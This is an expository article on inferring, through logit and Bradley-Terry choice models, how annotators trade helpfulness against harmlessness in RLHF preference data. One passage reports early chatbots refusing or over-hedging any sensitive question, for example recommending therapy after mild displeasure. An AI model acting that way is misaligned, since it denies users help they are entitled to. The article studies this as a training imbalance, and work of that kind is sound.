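# Estimating how annotators trade helpfulness against harmlessness from pairwise preference data

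## What the exchange rate is and how it is estimated from pairwise choices

Pairwise preference data show which of two AI responses to the same prompt an annotator marked as better. Companies and universities collect large amounts of these data to train chatbots. Much of this work focuses on helpfulness and harmlessness. A response is helpful to the extent that it does what the user wanted, and harmless to the extent that it avoids hurting the user or anyone else. Often the same response is better on both. But when a user asks for something dangerous, and one response explains how to do it while the other declines, an annotator who must pick one has to give up some of one quality to get some of the other.

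The exchange rate, R, is the number of helpfulness points an annotator would give up for one more point of harmlessness. Annotators are not normally asked for this number, but an analyst may be able to infer it from their choices, as economists infer what shoppers would pay for a product feature from the products they pick.

### From choices to a reward model

Developers mostly use preference data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine model outputs per prompt. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs. The researchers used the resulting pairs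 to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, an optimisation algorithm adjusted GPT-3 so that its responses earned higher numbers.

The number gets its meaning from a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to one prompt, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

The difference between the scores is the log-odds of choosing A, or the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. A difference of 0 means even odds, 1 means that A is chosen about 73% of the time, and 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

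The formula also describes people's choices reasonably well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared predicted with actual choices at the AI company Anthropic. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data gave very accurate probabilities, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

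The reward model outputs a single score that reflects whatever mixture of considerations influenced the annotators' choices. Nobody sets a weight for helpfulness or harmlessness in this procedure.

### What the annotators judge

An annotator comparing two responses may be asked which is better all things considered, which is more helpful, or which is less harmful. The answer to the first question is an overall label, and the answers to the other two are component labels.

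Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness labels in two separate streams. In the first, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with any text-based task and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the second, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* reply. The initial batch had 44,000 comparisons from the first stream and 42,000 from the second, and each pair was labelled only for its own stream.

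The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. But the detailed instructions for the helpfulness task say that the assistant should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour, and should politely refuse a highly inappropriate request. A worker who followed them would sometimes have marked a refusal as the more helpful reply, so these helpfulness labels may partly reflect harmlessness.

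*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness more sharply. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse, and called it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness, which the guidelines base on clarity, relevance and quality. Early talks with the annotation team suggested that workers might struggle with these "artificially decoupled" dimensions, so the researchers wrote two guides to help them.

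In one example, the user asks how to become a serial killer. One reply gives a complete, well-organised answer, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The first reply is more helpful but also more harmful, so the two form a conflict pair. Annotators who choose the better reply overall in a conflict pair have to trade helpfulness against harmlessness.

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, went on to collect both component labels and overall labels for shared question-answer pairs, in a dataset of 166,800 comparisons. Two of the pairs they print show that refusals and conflict pairs are not the same thing. In one, a user wants to bribe an official. The reply that warns against it and suggests a lawyer won on harmlessness, as one would expect, but it won on helpfulness too, so there was nothing to trade. In the other, a user wants to break into a government database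 and both replies go along with it. The annotators called both unsafe, yet they judged one more helpful and the other less harmful: a conflict pair without a refusal in it. (These annotators did not work alone. GPT-4 proposed labels, with its reasoning, and the humans revised them, so a rate estimated from this dataset would belong to people working with a model's advice.)

Datasets of this kind are still in use. The experiments in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) use a 10,000-sample version of the Peking data and HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's comparisons, with about 160,000 samples.

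Annotators often disagree, so any model of their choices must allow for a lot of noise. Random choices between two options would agree half the time. For *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset that ranks helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the agreement rate was 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness. Dai and colleagues report 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness, but 61.65% when they asked for a single overall judgment. The lower figure could mean that people trade the two qualities at different rates, or just that the combined question is harder to answer consistently. Agreement rates alone cannot show which explanation is right.

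### Why the trade-off matters

Training a chatbot on overall preference labels builds in a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, whether or not anyone decided how much helpfulness to give up for a point of harmlessness. In a conflict pair, where one response is more helpful and the other more harmless, the reward model has to score one above the other (exact ties aside). Optimisation then pushes the chatbot towards the kind of response that scores higher.

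Annotators' instructions sometimes partly determine the exchange rate, R. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in the training data, even when a user requested something potentially harmful, but asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. An analyst who estimated R from each set of labels would expect two different values because the instructions differed.

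When helpfulness and harmlessness are labelled separately, someone has to decide how to combine the labels, which makes the trade-off explicit. Bai and colleagues varied the share of harmlessness data from none to all in steps of 10%, and in other runs multiplied the harmlessness part of the training objective by 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other, which shows how directly the two sets of judgments conflict. The balance also affected the finished chatbots. At an earlier stage of the project, many of them answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness, and partly fixed the problem by training on a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts, which adjusted the trade-off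 without expressing it as an exchange rate.

Dai and colleagues did put a number on it. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness, which they call cost, and in one set of experiments they rewarded the chatbot with

helpfulness score − ν × cost score.

The multiplier ν is an exchange rate set by hand and expressed in the units of the two models' scores. The researchers tried seven values between 0.01 and 100. At 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, the chatbot improved on one quality at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 worked better, but still did worse than the researchers' method, which adjusts the multiplier during training according to how harmful the responses currently are.

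They also ran the conventional procedure on overall labels. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than under their own method. Ji and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. With overall labels, their fine-tuned Llama 2 model beat its starting point on helpfulness in 84.3% of comparisons and on harmlessness in 88.6%; with component labels, the figures were 87.4% and 94.0%. Both studies changed the training algorithm along with the labels, so neither isolates the effect of the labels, but they do show that the choice of pipeline changes the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer who uses overall labels has no multiplier that shows what the resulting balance is.

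### The logit model with attributes

To estimate an exchange rate from overall labels, an analyst has to separate how much each quality contributes to the single score, usually with a logit model that includes attributes. *logitr* (Helveston, 2022), a paper on software for estimating such models, gives the standard derivation. It starts from the assumptions that people choose the option that gives them the most utility and that the analyst can observe only part of that utility.

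Let H be a response's helpfulness rating and S its harmlessness rating, with higher S meaning less harmful. The annotator's utility from response A is

U(A) = bH × H(A) + bS × S(A) + e(A).

The weights bH and bS express how much a point of each quality counts. The error term e(A) stands for everything else that sways the annotator, such as tone, length or a lapse of attention. The annotator picks A if U(A) is larger than U(B). Suppose now that the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians favour because the algebra then works out neatly. Writing V for utility without the error term, the probability of choosing A becomes

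P(A chosen over B) = exp(V(A)) / [exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B))].

Dividing this by the matching probability for B and taking the logarithm leaves V(A) − V(B), or, written out,

log-odds of choosing A over B = bH × (helpfulness difference) + bS × (harmlessness difference).

Each difference is A's rating minus B's. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of two ratings in place of the reward model's score. Anything that raises or lowers both responses' utilities equally, such as an effect of the prompt, cancels out.

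Each pair supplies one row of data, containing the helpfulness difference, the harmlessness difference, and which response won. The software then searches for the values of bH and bS that make the recorded choices most probable. This search is easy for such a simple model because the probability, as a function of bH and bS, has a single peak.

The model requires data that preference datasets do not always include. Component labels show only which response is more helpful or more harmless, but the formula uses the size of each difference. The analyst therefore needs ratings, either from people who score each response on a scale or from separate models like those of Dai and colleagues. The model also treats every point on a scale as equal, so a step from 1 to 2 on harmlessness counts as much as a step from 4 to 5. The exchange rate also depends on the scales themselves. If raters scored harmlessness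 out of ten instead of five and the helpfulness scale stayed the same, each harmlessness point would be worth roughly half as much.

### The exchange rate as a ratio of weights

Suppose a response becomes one point more harmless and at the same time loses R points of helpfulness. Its utility rises by bS and falls by bH × R. The annotator is indifferent to the change if the two cancel, which happens when

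R = bS / bH.

Economists call this quantity the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one good that a person would give up for a little more of another while remaining equally well off. Helpfulness is the numeraire, meaning that the rate is expressed in units of helpfulness, as prices are expressed in money. bH must not be zero, because an amount of helpfulness can't express how much harmlessness is worth to someone who places no value on helpfulness.

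An invented example will serve from this point on. Raters have scored responses on 5-point scales for helpfulness and harmlessness, other annotators have supplied overall labels, and an analyst has fitted the logit model with these results:

| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness weight, bH | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Harmlessness weight, bS | 0.60 | 0.15 |

An estimate's standard error measures how much it would typically vary between samples of the same size. The two estimates have a correlation of +0.5, so a sample that gives a high value for one weight tends to give a high value for the other. The estimated exchange rate is the harmlessness weight divided by the helpfulness weight, or 0.60 / 0.30 = 2. By this estimate, an annotator would give up two points of helpfulness for one point of harmlessness, but the standard errors are large enough that the true rate could be quite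 different from 2.

Each response can be plotted as a point on a graph with harmlessness on the horizontal axis and helpfulness on the vertical axis. The responses that the annotator values as much as one scoring 3 on both scales lie on a straight line through that point, which falls two helpfulness points for every harmlessness point gained. This indifference line runs from a very helpful but rather harmful response (helpfulness 5, harmlessness 2) to a nearly useless but fairly safe one (helpfulness 1, harmlessness 4). The annotator prefers any response above the line to any response on it. A larger R would make the line steeper.

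Now take a conflict pair. Response A has a helpfulness rating of 5 and a harmlessness rating of 2; response B has 3 and 4. A leads by two points on helpfulness and trails by two on harmlessness, so the log-odds of choosing A are

0.30 × 2 + 0.60 × (−2) = −0.6,

and the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(0.6)), or about 35%. Annotators would pick the safer response in roughly two out of three such pairs. The rate alone does not determine that figure: weights of 0.60 and 1.20 would give 23% with R still at 2, because the scale of the weights cancels from the ratio.

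At an exchange rate of 2, if response A trails by two points on harmlessness, it needs a four-point lead on helpfulness for even odds, which is the largest lead a 5-point scale allows. If A trails by three points, no lead in helpfulness can make up for it. On these scales, a rate of 2 therefore means that a wide gap in harmlessness almost decides the choice.

### Willingness to pay, and a precedent in AI evaluation

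Economists have long computed ratios of this kind. When one of the attributes in a choice model is price, the ratio is a willingness to pay. Helveston describes the typical procedure, which is to estimate the weights and then divide an attribute's weight by minus the price weight. The minus sign is needed because buyers dislike higher prices. R doesn't need one because annotators want more helpfulness. R is otherwise calculated the same way, but it measures how much helpfulness, rather than money, annotators would give up for more harmlessness.

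An earlier AI paper, *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), also uses the marginal rate of substitution. It presents a platform that ranks language models on several measures at once, including accuracy, speed and memory use. To combine these measures, the platform converts each into units of performance using marginal rates of substitution, called "exchange rates" in the paper. If model builders give up half a gigabyte of memory savings for each extra point of accuracy, a gigabyte saved is worth two points. The platform then takes a weighted average, with half the weight on performance by default.

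The method calculates the rates from the models' own performance and memory use. It ranks the models by performance, divides the difference in memory between each neighbouring pair by the difference in performance, and averages the results. In the published scores for one language-understanding task, the top two models, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, differ by 0.47 points of performance and 0.89 gigabytes of memory, which gives about 1.9 gigabytes per point. Two places further down, ALBERT and T5 differ by only 0.13 points but by 8.44 gigabytes, which gives about 65 gigabytes per point. ALBERT is better than T5 on both measures, so this pair involves no trade-off, but the method still includes it by taking the absolute value of the slope. If all models performed equally well, the rate would be undefined because the method would be dividing by zero.

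Ma and colleagues present these rates as a starting point and let users change the weights. On the sentiment-analysis leaderboard, giving more weight to speed and memory moves the small, fast FastText model above T5, which uses a lot of memory. They had little alternative to adjustable weights, because they had no direct access to anyone's utility function. A leaderboard records how models perform, not which models people choose. In preference data, an overall label on a conflict pair does record a person's choice between two options.

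## Three views on whether preference data reveal an exchange rate

People who work with preference data disagree about whether annotators' choices reveal an exchange rate. Some fit choice models to labels and read the weights as measures of what people value. Others think overall labels are the wrong data for estimating the rate. Still others doubt that annotators have a single rate. Few state a view on R itself, and more often they make a broader claim about preferences or follow a practice that makes sense only if one of these views is right.

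### Standard choice models can estimate the rate

Transport economists have long dealt with a similar problem, and they can estimate what a minute is worth to commuters without asking them. Commuters choose between slow, cheap trains and fast, expensive ones, and economists fit a logit model to these choices, with one weight for travel time and another for cost. The time weight divided by the cost weight is the value of travel time. If an extra minute lowers utility by 0.05 and an extra pound lowers it by 0.25, a minute is worth 20 pence, or £12 an hour.

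Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, treats this division as the ordinary definition of a valuation. Hess, a choice modeller at the University of Leeds, is trying to settle disputes about how to write such models, and both sides assume that choices reveal a valuation. Hess points out that any attribute can be the numeraire, not only money, so a transport analyst could express costs in minutes, much as R uses points of helpfulness.

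On this view, an annotator choosing between two responses is like a commuter choosing between two trains. If the exchange rate depends on the annotator or the prompt, the standard remedy is to add terms that let the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness vary accordingly. The analyst can then estimate disagreement among annotators as well.

AI researchers already estimate exchange rates this way, but from language models' choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an environmental exchange rate. An AI agent with a rate of two is indifferent between keeping two tokens of its own payoff and delivering one unit of environmental benefit. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers a model's willingness to pay from its choices.

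Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, came closer to doing this with human labels. They took 5,240 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people talk to two models at once and pick the better reply. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, scored the responses from 0 to 3 on most of 29 properties, such as "harmless", "relevant" and "admit limits". For each property, the researchers kept only which response did better, recorded as +1 for response A, −1 for response B and 0 for a tie. They then used Bayesian logistic regression to estimate a weight for each property. This method starts from a prior belief about the weights (here, that each is probably close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive) and updates it using the recorded choices. The prior matters because the researchers fitted a separate model for each kind of request, often with only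 400 pairs to estimate 29 weights, and without a prior, chance patterns in so few pairs could easily produce large weights.

Li and colleagues reported each property's weight as the probability that a response wins if it does better on that property and ties on all the others. For human judges, averaged over the kinds of request, this probability was 62.9% for having fewer severe errors and 52.5% for having fewer moderate errors. When the request was unsafe, "harmless" was one of the three properties that people valued least, along with "polite" and "admit limits".

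None of these figures is an exchange rate. Li and colleagues never divided one weight by another, and they would have had trouble finding a denominator for R because "helpful" is not among the 29 properties. Relevance, rich information, satisfied constraints and freedom from errors each cover part of helpfulness. The researchers also discarded the size of the differences, so a weight measures the value of scoring higher on a property by any margin, not the value of each point.

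Still, we can convert the probabilities back into weights and compare their ratios. For people, the weights are about 0.53 for severe errors and 0.10 for moderate ones, a ratio of roughly 5. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo judge the pairs, and its probabilities of 76.2% and 58.0% correspond to weights of 1.16 and 0.32, a ratio of 3.6. They concluded that humans are less sensitive to errors, and the human weights are smaller in absolute terms. But noisier choices alone would also shrink every weight. Relative to moderate errors, people weighted severe ones more heavily than GPT-4-Turbo did, though this is rough arithmetic on averages, and the human ratio is fragile because its denominator is only about 0.10. A choice modeller would take the comparison as a reason to report ratios, because noise changes all the weights by the same factor, which cancels in a ratio.

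*Dataset Featurization* (2025) includes a similar linear model for HH-RLHF, in which "includes educational content" has the largest coefficient, 0.283. For this dataset, even a model with one weight for helpfulness and one for harmlessness would not yield R. Annotators labelled the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs separately, so the relative size of the weights would depend partly on how many pairs of each kind there were.

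An estimated rate that failed to predict new choices would be evidence against this view. If R is 2, as in the invented example, annotators should split evenly between two responses when one is a point worse on harmlessness and two points better on helpfulness, and also when those gaps double. If they chose the safer response nine times out of ten with the larger gaps, the exchange rate would not be constant, however well the model fitted on average. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their model, which assumes that the properties act independently and so may miss interactions between them.

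An exchange rate is also hard to interpret if it depends on how helpfulness and safety are measured. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, fitted weights to 29,347 ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated responses from 21 models. They used the number of cautionary phrases as a proxy for safety, and the response's closeness in meaning to the prompt as a proxy for helpfulness. An increase of one standard deviation in closeness to the prompt was associated with 3.69 more points on the 100-point rating scale, while the same increase in cautionary phrases was associated with 0.05 more. Dividing the smaller number by the larger gives an exchange rate of about 0.01, which would suggest that people care almost nothing about safety. But the phrase count had almost no association with how safe participants found the responses they chose, and closeness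 to the prompt had little association with how helpful they found them, so the ratio has very little to do with helpfulness or harmlessness.

### Overall labels are the wrong data

Dai and colleagues built Safe RLHF because they believed a single overall judgment mixes helpfulness and harmlessness, which a developer needs to measure separately. They argue partly from label quality, saying that crowdworkers get confused when they have to weigh one against the other. Crowdworkers agreed with one another less on overall judgments than on separate ones. They also agreed less with the researchers, who checked a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

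The rest of their case is about control: they want the developer, not the annotators, to set the balance. Dai and colleagues state the goal as a limit on harm:

maximise the average helpfulness score, subject to average cost score + d ≤ 0.

The cost score has a meaningful zero because annotators marked every response safe or unsafe, and training pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. The developer tightens or loosens the limit by changing d. The algorithm enforces the limit through λ, a multiplier on the cost score that rises while the chatbot exceeds the limit and falls once it complies.

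Economists would call λ a shadow price. At the solution, it measures how much the helpfulness score would rise if the developer loosened the limit a little. So Safe RLHF produces an exchange rate of a kind, but it depends on the limit, the training prompts and what the chatbot can do, not on the annotators' own trade-offs. If the chatbot ends up well inside the limit, λ goes to zero and training no longer rewards further harmlessness, however much helpfulness the annotators would have given up for it.

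Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the chatbot more helpful. This is a strong argument that a developer can manage without knowing R. It is a much weaker argument that overall labels cannot reveal R, which Dai and colleagues do not claim. Their objection is to mixing the two goals in one training objective, which they call unreliable. Their component labels could not reveal R, because knowing that A is more helpful and B less harmful does not show which one the annotator would pick.

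Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, criticize the labels themselves, writing that existing methods collect "the wrong kind of preference data". Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another improves the wording on two. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, though most people would rather have the medical correction. The labels record which response won each comparison but not by how much, and Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best model from such labels alone.

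The usual defence is that the Bradley-Terry model recovers strength of preference from choice frequencies. Whitfill and Slocum reply with two pairs. In one, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and its rival gives dangerous advice. Nearly everybody would choose the better response in both cases, so the frequencies match although the stakes are wildly different. Besides, most datasets have one label per pair, and nobody can read a frequency off a single label. (A logit model with attributes gets around this last difficulty by pooling pairs with similar differences.)

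Their remedy also comes from economics. They had five labellers state how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. No money changed hands. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than ordinary labelling. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on ordinary choices. The comparison somewhat favoured the first model, since only that model had been trained on the kind of label used to score both. Even so, the gap should have been small if ordinary choices already captured the strength of people's preferences.

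How much of this applies to R is debatable. Whitfill and Slocum are worried about trade-offs between prompts, where no annotator compares the medical correction with the better wording. R is about two qualities of responses to the same prompt, and an overall label on a conflict pair shows which quality outweighed the other. The objection does apply if most of an analyst's pairs contain no conflict, because choice frequencies close to 100% can then hide large differences in importance, as in the spelling and health examples. Conflict pairs with near-even odds don't have this problem.

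Other theorists ask for richer data. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, want repeated labels from the same annotator and an option to abstain, because single forced choices cannot separate lasting disagreement from noise. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) also relies on repeated comparisons, while Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, recommend having people pick the best of three options. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), anonymous choices cannot reveal the average reward when users differ. These results concern quantities other than R, but they become a problem for R when annotators have different rates and the analyst wants to estimate the average rate or learn whether the differences are real.

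An analyst could test this view by estimating R from ordinary overall labels, then estimating it again from repeated labels, abstentions and stated strengths of preference collected from the same annotators. If all the estimates agreed, the ordinary labels would have been good enough, and the case for this view would be much weaker.

### There is no single rate to find

An annotator might always choose the less harmful response and consider helpfulness only to break ties. Economists call this a lexicographic preference. No gain in helpfulness can make up for any loss of harmlessness, so the annotator has no finite exchange rate between the two.

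A logit model will estimate an exchange rate even for an annotator who follows a lexicographic rule, always choosing the less harmful response and using helpfulness only to break ties. Suppose both qualities are rated in whole numbers on 5-point scales. The largest possible lead in helpfulness is four points and the smallest gap in harmlessness is one, so any rate above four points of helpfulness per point of harmlessness ranks all pairs exactly as the lexicographic rule does. An estimate of 6 could therefore come from an annotator who gives harmlessness a high but finite weight, or from one who would never trade it for helpfulness.

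Thresholds cause a similar problem. Some annotators may reject any response they consider unsafe and choose the more helpful one when both are safe. For them, no amount of helpfulness makes up for being unsafe, and extra harmlessness doesn't affect their choice between safe responses. Safe RLHF uses a similar limit but applies it to the average across responses instead of to each one.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, go further and argue that some trade-offs have no answer even for the person making them. In their model, a person has several priorities, each with its own authority. In their example, a runaway trolley will kill either a thousand people or the person's mother. Saving as many people as possible conflicts with protecting one's family, and the person may never reach a verdict. People who must choose anyway may fall back on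 their top priority, a bias, or chance. Flanigan and Si prove that score-based models such as Bradley-Terry are the special case in which such inner conflict does not affect behaviour. When they simulated people who resolved their indecision in ways the model did not account for, accuracy fell sharply on some measures and modestly on others.

Their second worry is about priorities for a whole system rather than a single case. For example, an annotator may want a chatbot to refuse men and women equally often, but can't express this by comparing two responses to one prompt.

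Flanigan and Si would keep pairwise comparisons but let people report that they are undecided. In their simulations, this considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn someone's preferences. Most of their examples are decisions like the trolley problem, with few and clearly defined options, but they hold that their argument also applies to language models.

Other critics doubt that labels express settled values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often construct a preference on the spot or have none. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, argue that a single choice does not show how an annotator balanced conflicting principles. Neither group denies that people weigh competing considerations. Buyl and colleagues borrow from legal philosophy the idea that principles have weight, whereas rules apply completely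 or not at all. This is closer to a logit model than to a lexicographic rule. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from.

Annotators may also want different things. If half of them would give up 0.5 points of helpfulness for a point of harmlessness and the other half would give up 4, the average of 2.25 describes none of them. A choice modeller can handle this by estimating a distribution of rates instead of a single rate. It is harder to model annotators who refuse to trade or whose answers depend on the wording of the question.

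The conclusion that annotators lack an exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness extends these critics' claims about preferences in general, and none of them states it outright. A fairly simple experiment could count against it. Researchers could hold the difference in harmlessness between two responses fixed and gradually make the more harmful one more helpful. Annotators with an exchange rate should begin to switch to that response around the helpfulness lead that their R predicts, while annotators with a lexicographic rule should never switch. Ghafouri and colleagues list further signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time, survives rewording, predicts what the person does and fits with the person's related attitudes. If most annotators' rates passed these tests and were close together, the view would be largely refuted.

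### What the disagreement turns on

Four questions divide the three views:

- Do the data identify the rate? Choice modellers think that ordinary overall labels can be enough, provided the pairs vary in the right ways. Their critics want repeated labels, abstentions or stated strengths of preference.
- Can an analyst state its uncertainty honestly? The researchers behind *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* summarised their exchange rates by medians because the rates were unbounded and skewed, and R is a ratio of the same kind.
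- Do annotators share it, or does one number average over people who want different things?
- Does it survive a change of prompt or question format? Li and colleagues fitted separate models to different kinds of request because people's preferences varied so much between them.

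## What the data must contain for the rate to be identified

The exchange rate R is identified, in the statistical sense, if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely. Collecting more labels can then make up for a small sample. But if R is not identified, even another million labels of the same kind would leave the same range of values possible. Whether ordinary overall labels are enough therefore depends on which pairs the annotators saw and what they had to decide about them.

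### The scale of the weights cancels

Suppose an annotator values a point of helpfulness at aH and a point of harmlessness at aS, and that random influences on each choice have a spread of s. Only the size of the values relative to the noise affects the choices, so the logit model recovers

bH = aH / s and bS = aS / s.

If an annotator's values stay the same but their choices become twice as noisy, both estimated weights halve. Analysts therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether an annotator has weak values or strong values with more noise. As Hess puts it, "utility is identified only up to scale". Analysts usually fix the spread of the noise at a conventional value, but they could instead fix one of the weights and estimate the noise.

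Neither convention affects the exchange rate, because s drops out of the ratio:

R = bS / bH = (aS / s) / (aH / s) = aS / aH.

This works only if the same noise applies to both weights. Suppose annotators read dangerous responses attentively but skim harmless ones, so that their choices are twice as noisy in pairs that differ only in helpfulness. In the invented example, those pairs would give a helpfulness weight of 0.15 instead of 0.30. Dividing the harmlessness weight of 0.60 from the other pairs by 0.15 would give a rate of 4, when the true rate is 2.

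### Each conflict pair has a price

Take a conflict pair in which the safer response is g points more harmless and l points less helpful. An annotator who chooses it gives up l points of helpfulness for g points of harmlessness, so the price of a point of harmlessness is l/g. The log-odds of choosing the safer response are

bS × g − bH × l = bH × g × (R − l/g).

As long as annotators value helpfulness at all, they will tend to choose the safer response when R is above the price and the more helpful one when R is below it. Every choice is a piece of noisy evidence about which side of the price R lies on. With the weights from the invented example (0.30 and 0.60, so R is 2), the model predicts:

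| Helpfulness lost | Harmlessness gained | Price | Share choosing the safer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 71% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 43% |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 35% |

The share of annotators choosing the safer response crosses 50% where the helpfulness given up per point of harmlessness gained equals R. If the data contain ratios on both sides of that point, an analyst can bracket R without relying on the exact shape of the logistic curve. If every ratio were below 1, most annotators would choose the safer response throughout. Their choices would show that R is at least 1, but a more precise estimate would require extending the curve beyond the observed ratios. Whole-number ratings on 5-point scales allow only 11 different ratios, from 1/4 to 4, so they cannot bracket a rate outside that range.

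Now suppose that in every pair, the safer response loses one point of helpfulness for each point of safety it gains. The differences in helpfulness and safety are then proportional across pairs, and the log-odds of choosing the safer response reduce to (bS − bH) × g. Weights of 0.30 on helpfulness and 0.60 on safety predict the same choices as weights of 0.10 and 0.40, or 1.00 and 1.30, because bS − bH is 0.30 in each case, although the rates are 2, 4 and 1.3. More pairs with the same trade-off would only confirm that R is above 1.

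This condition has a counterpart in recent work on causal inference. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives conditions for predicting how people's choices would change if one feature of a response changed. One is that every combination of the relevant features has some chance of occurring. If two features are perfectly correlated, an analyst cannot separate their effects.

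They also tested what happens when the correlation is strong but imperfect. Using UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses from 0 to 5 on several qualities, they generated artificial preferences from a known rule: a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. A point of instruction-following was therefore worth three points of truthfulness. They trained reward models on the text and the resulting choices, without the scores, and varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data:

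| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column hardly changes, so an analyst who tested a model only on pairs like those in training would notice almost nothing wrong. The problem appears on pairs where each response is better on one of the two qualities, which are the pairs where an exchange rate matters. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, close to the value in the third row. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that unlimited data would solve the problem here, because the correlation is not perfect. When the differences are nearly proportional, R is still identified, but its estimate is imprecise.

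### What the easy pairs contribute

In many pairs, one response is both more helpful and less harmful. Anyone who values both qualities should choose it, whether their R is 0.1 or 10. Such a pair involves no trade-off, but it still affects the logit model's estimate of R, because in that model the frequency of "wrong" choices depends on the combined value of the better response's two advantages.

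Suppose an analyst knows only which response is better on each quality, and codes every difference as +1 or −1. In conflict pairs, annotators choose the safer response 60% of the time, so bS − bH is about 0.41. The easy pairs supply bS + bH, and the estimated rate depends on how often annotators get them right:

| Share choosing the response that is better on both | bH | bS | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
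| 80% | 0.49 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 1.27 | 1.67 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 2.09 | 2.50 | 1.2 |

The behaviour in conflict pairs is identical in all three rows. If noise follows the logistic formula, the easy pairs add legitimate information. But people also click the wrong button. If 8% of labels were random clicks, a true 99% in the easy pairs would fall to 95%, while 60% in the conflict pairs would fall only to 59%. The estimated rate would then drift upwards for reasons unrelated to values.

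Easy pairs are common. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people judged responses on four criteria and also named an overall winner. In 78% of the comparisons, one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Only 238 comparisons, under 1%, set the trust, ethics and safety criterion against the other three combined. A large dataset of everyday conversations may therefore contain little evidence about R.

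Pan and colleagues also show how to use conflict pairs without assuming a logistic curve, by treating each choice as a strict limit on the weights. If an annotator takes the safer response when it loses one point of helpfulness per point of harmlessness gained, their R must be above 1. If the same annotator refuses it when it loses three points of helpfulness per point of harmlessness, their R must be below 3. When the weights add up to one, these two choices put the harmlessness weight between 0.5 and 0.75.

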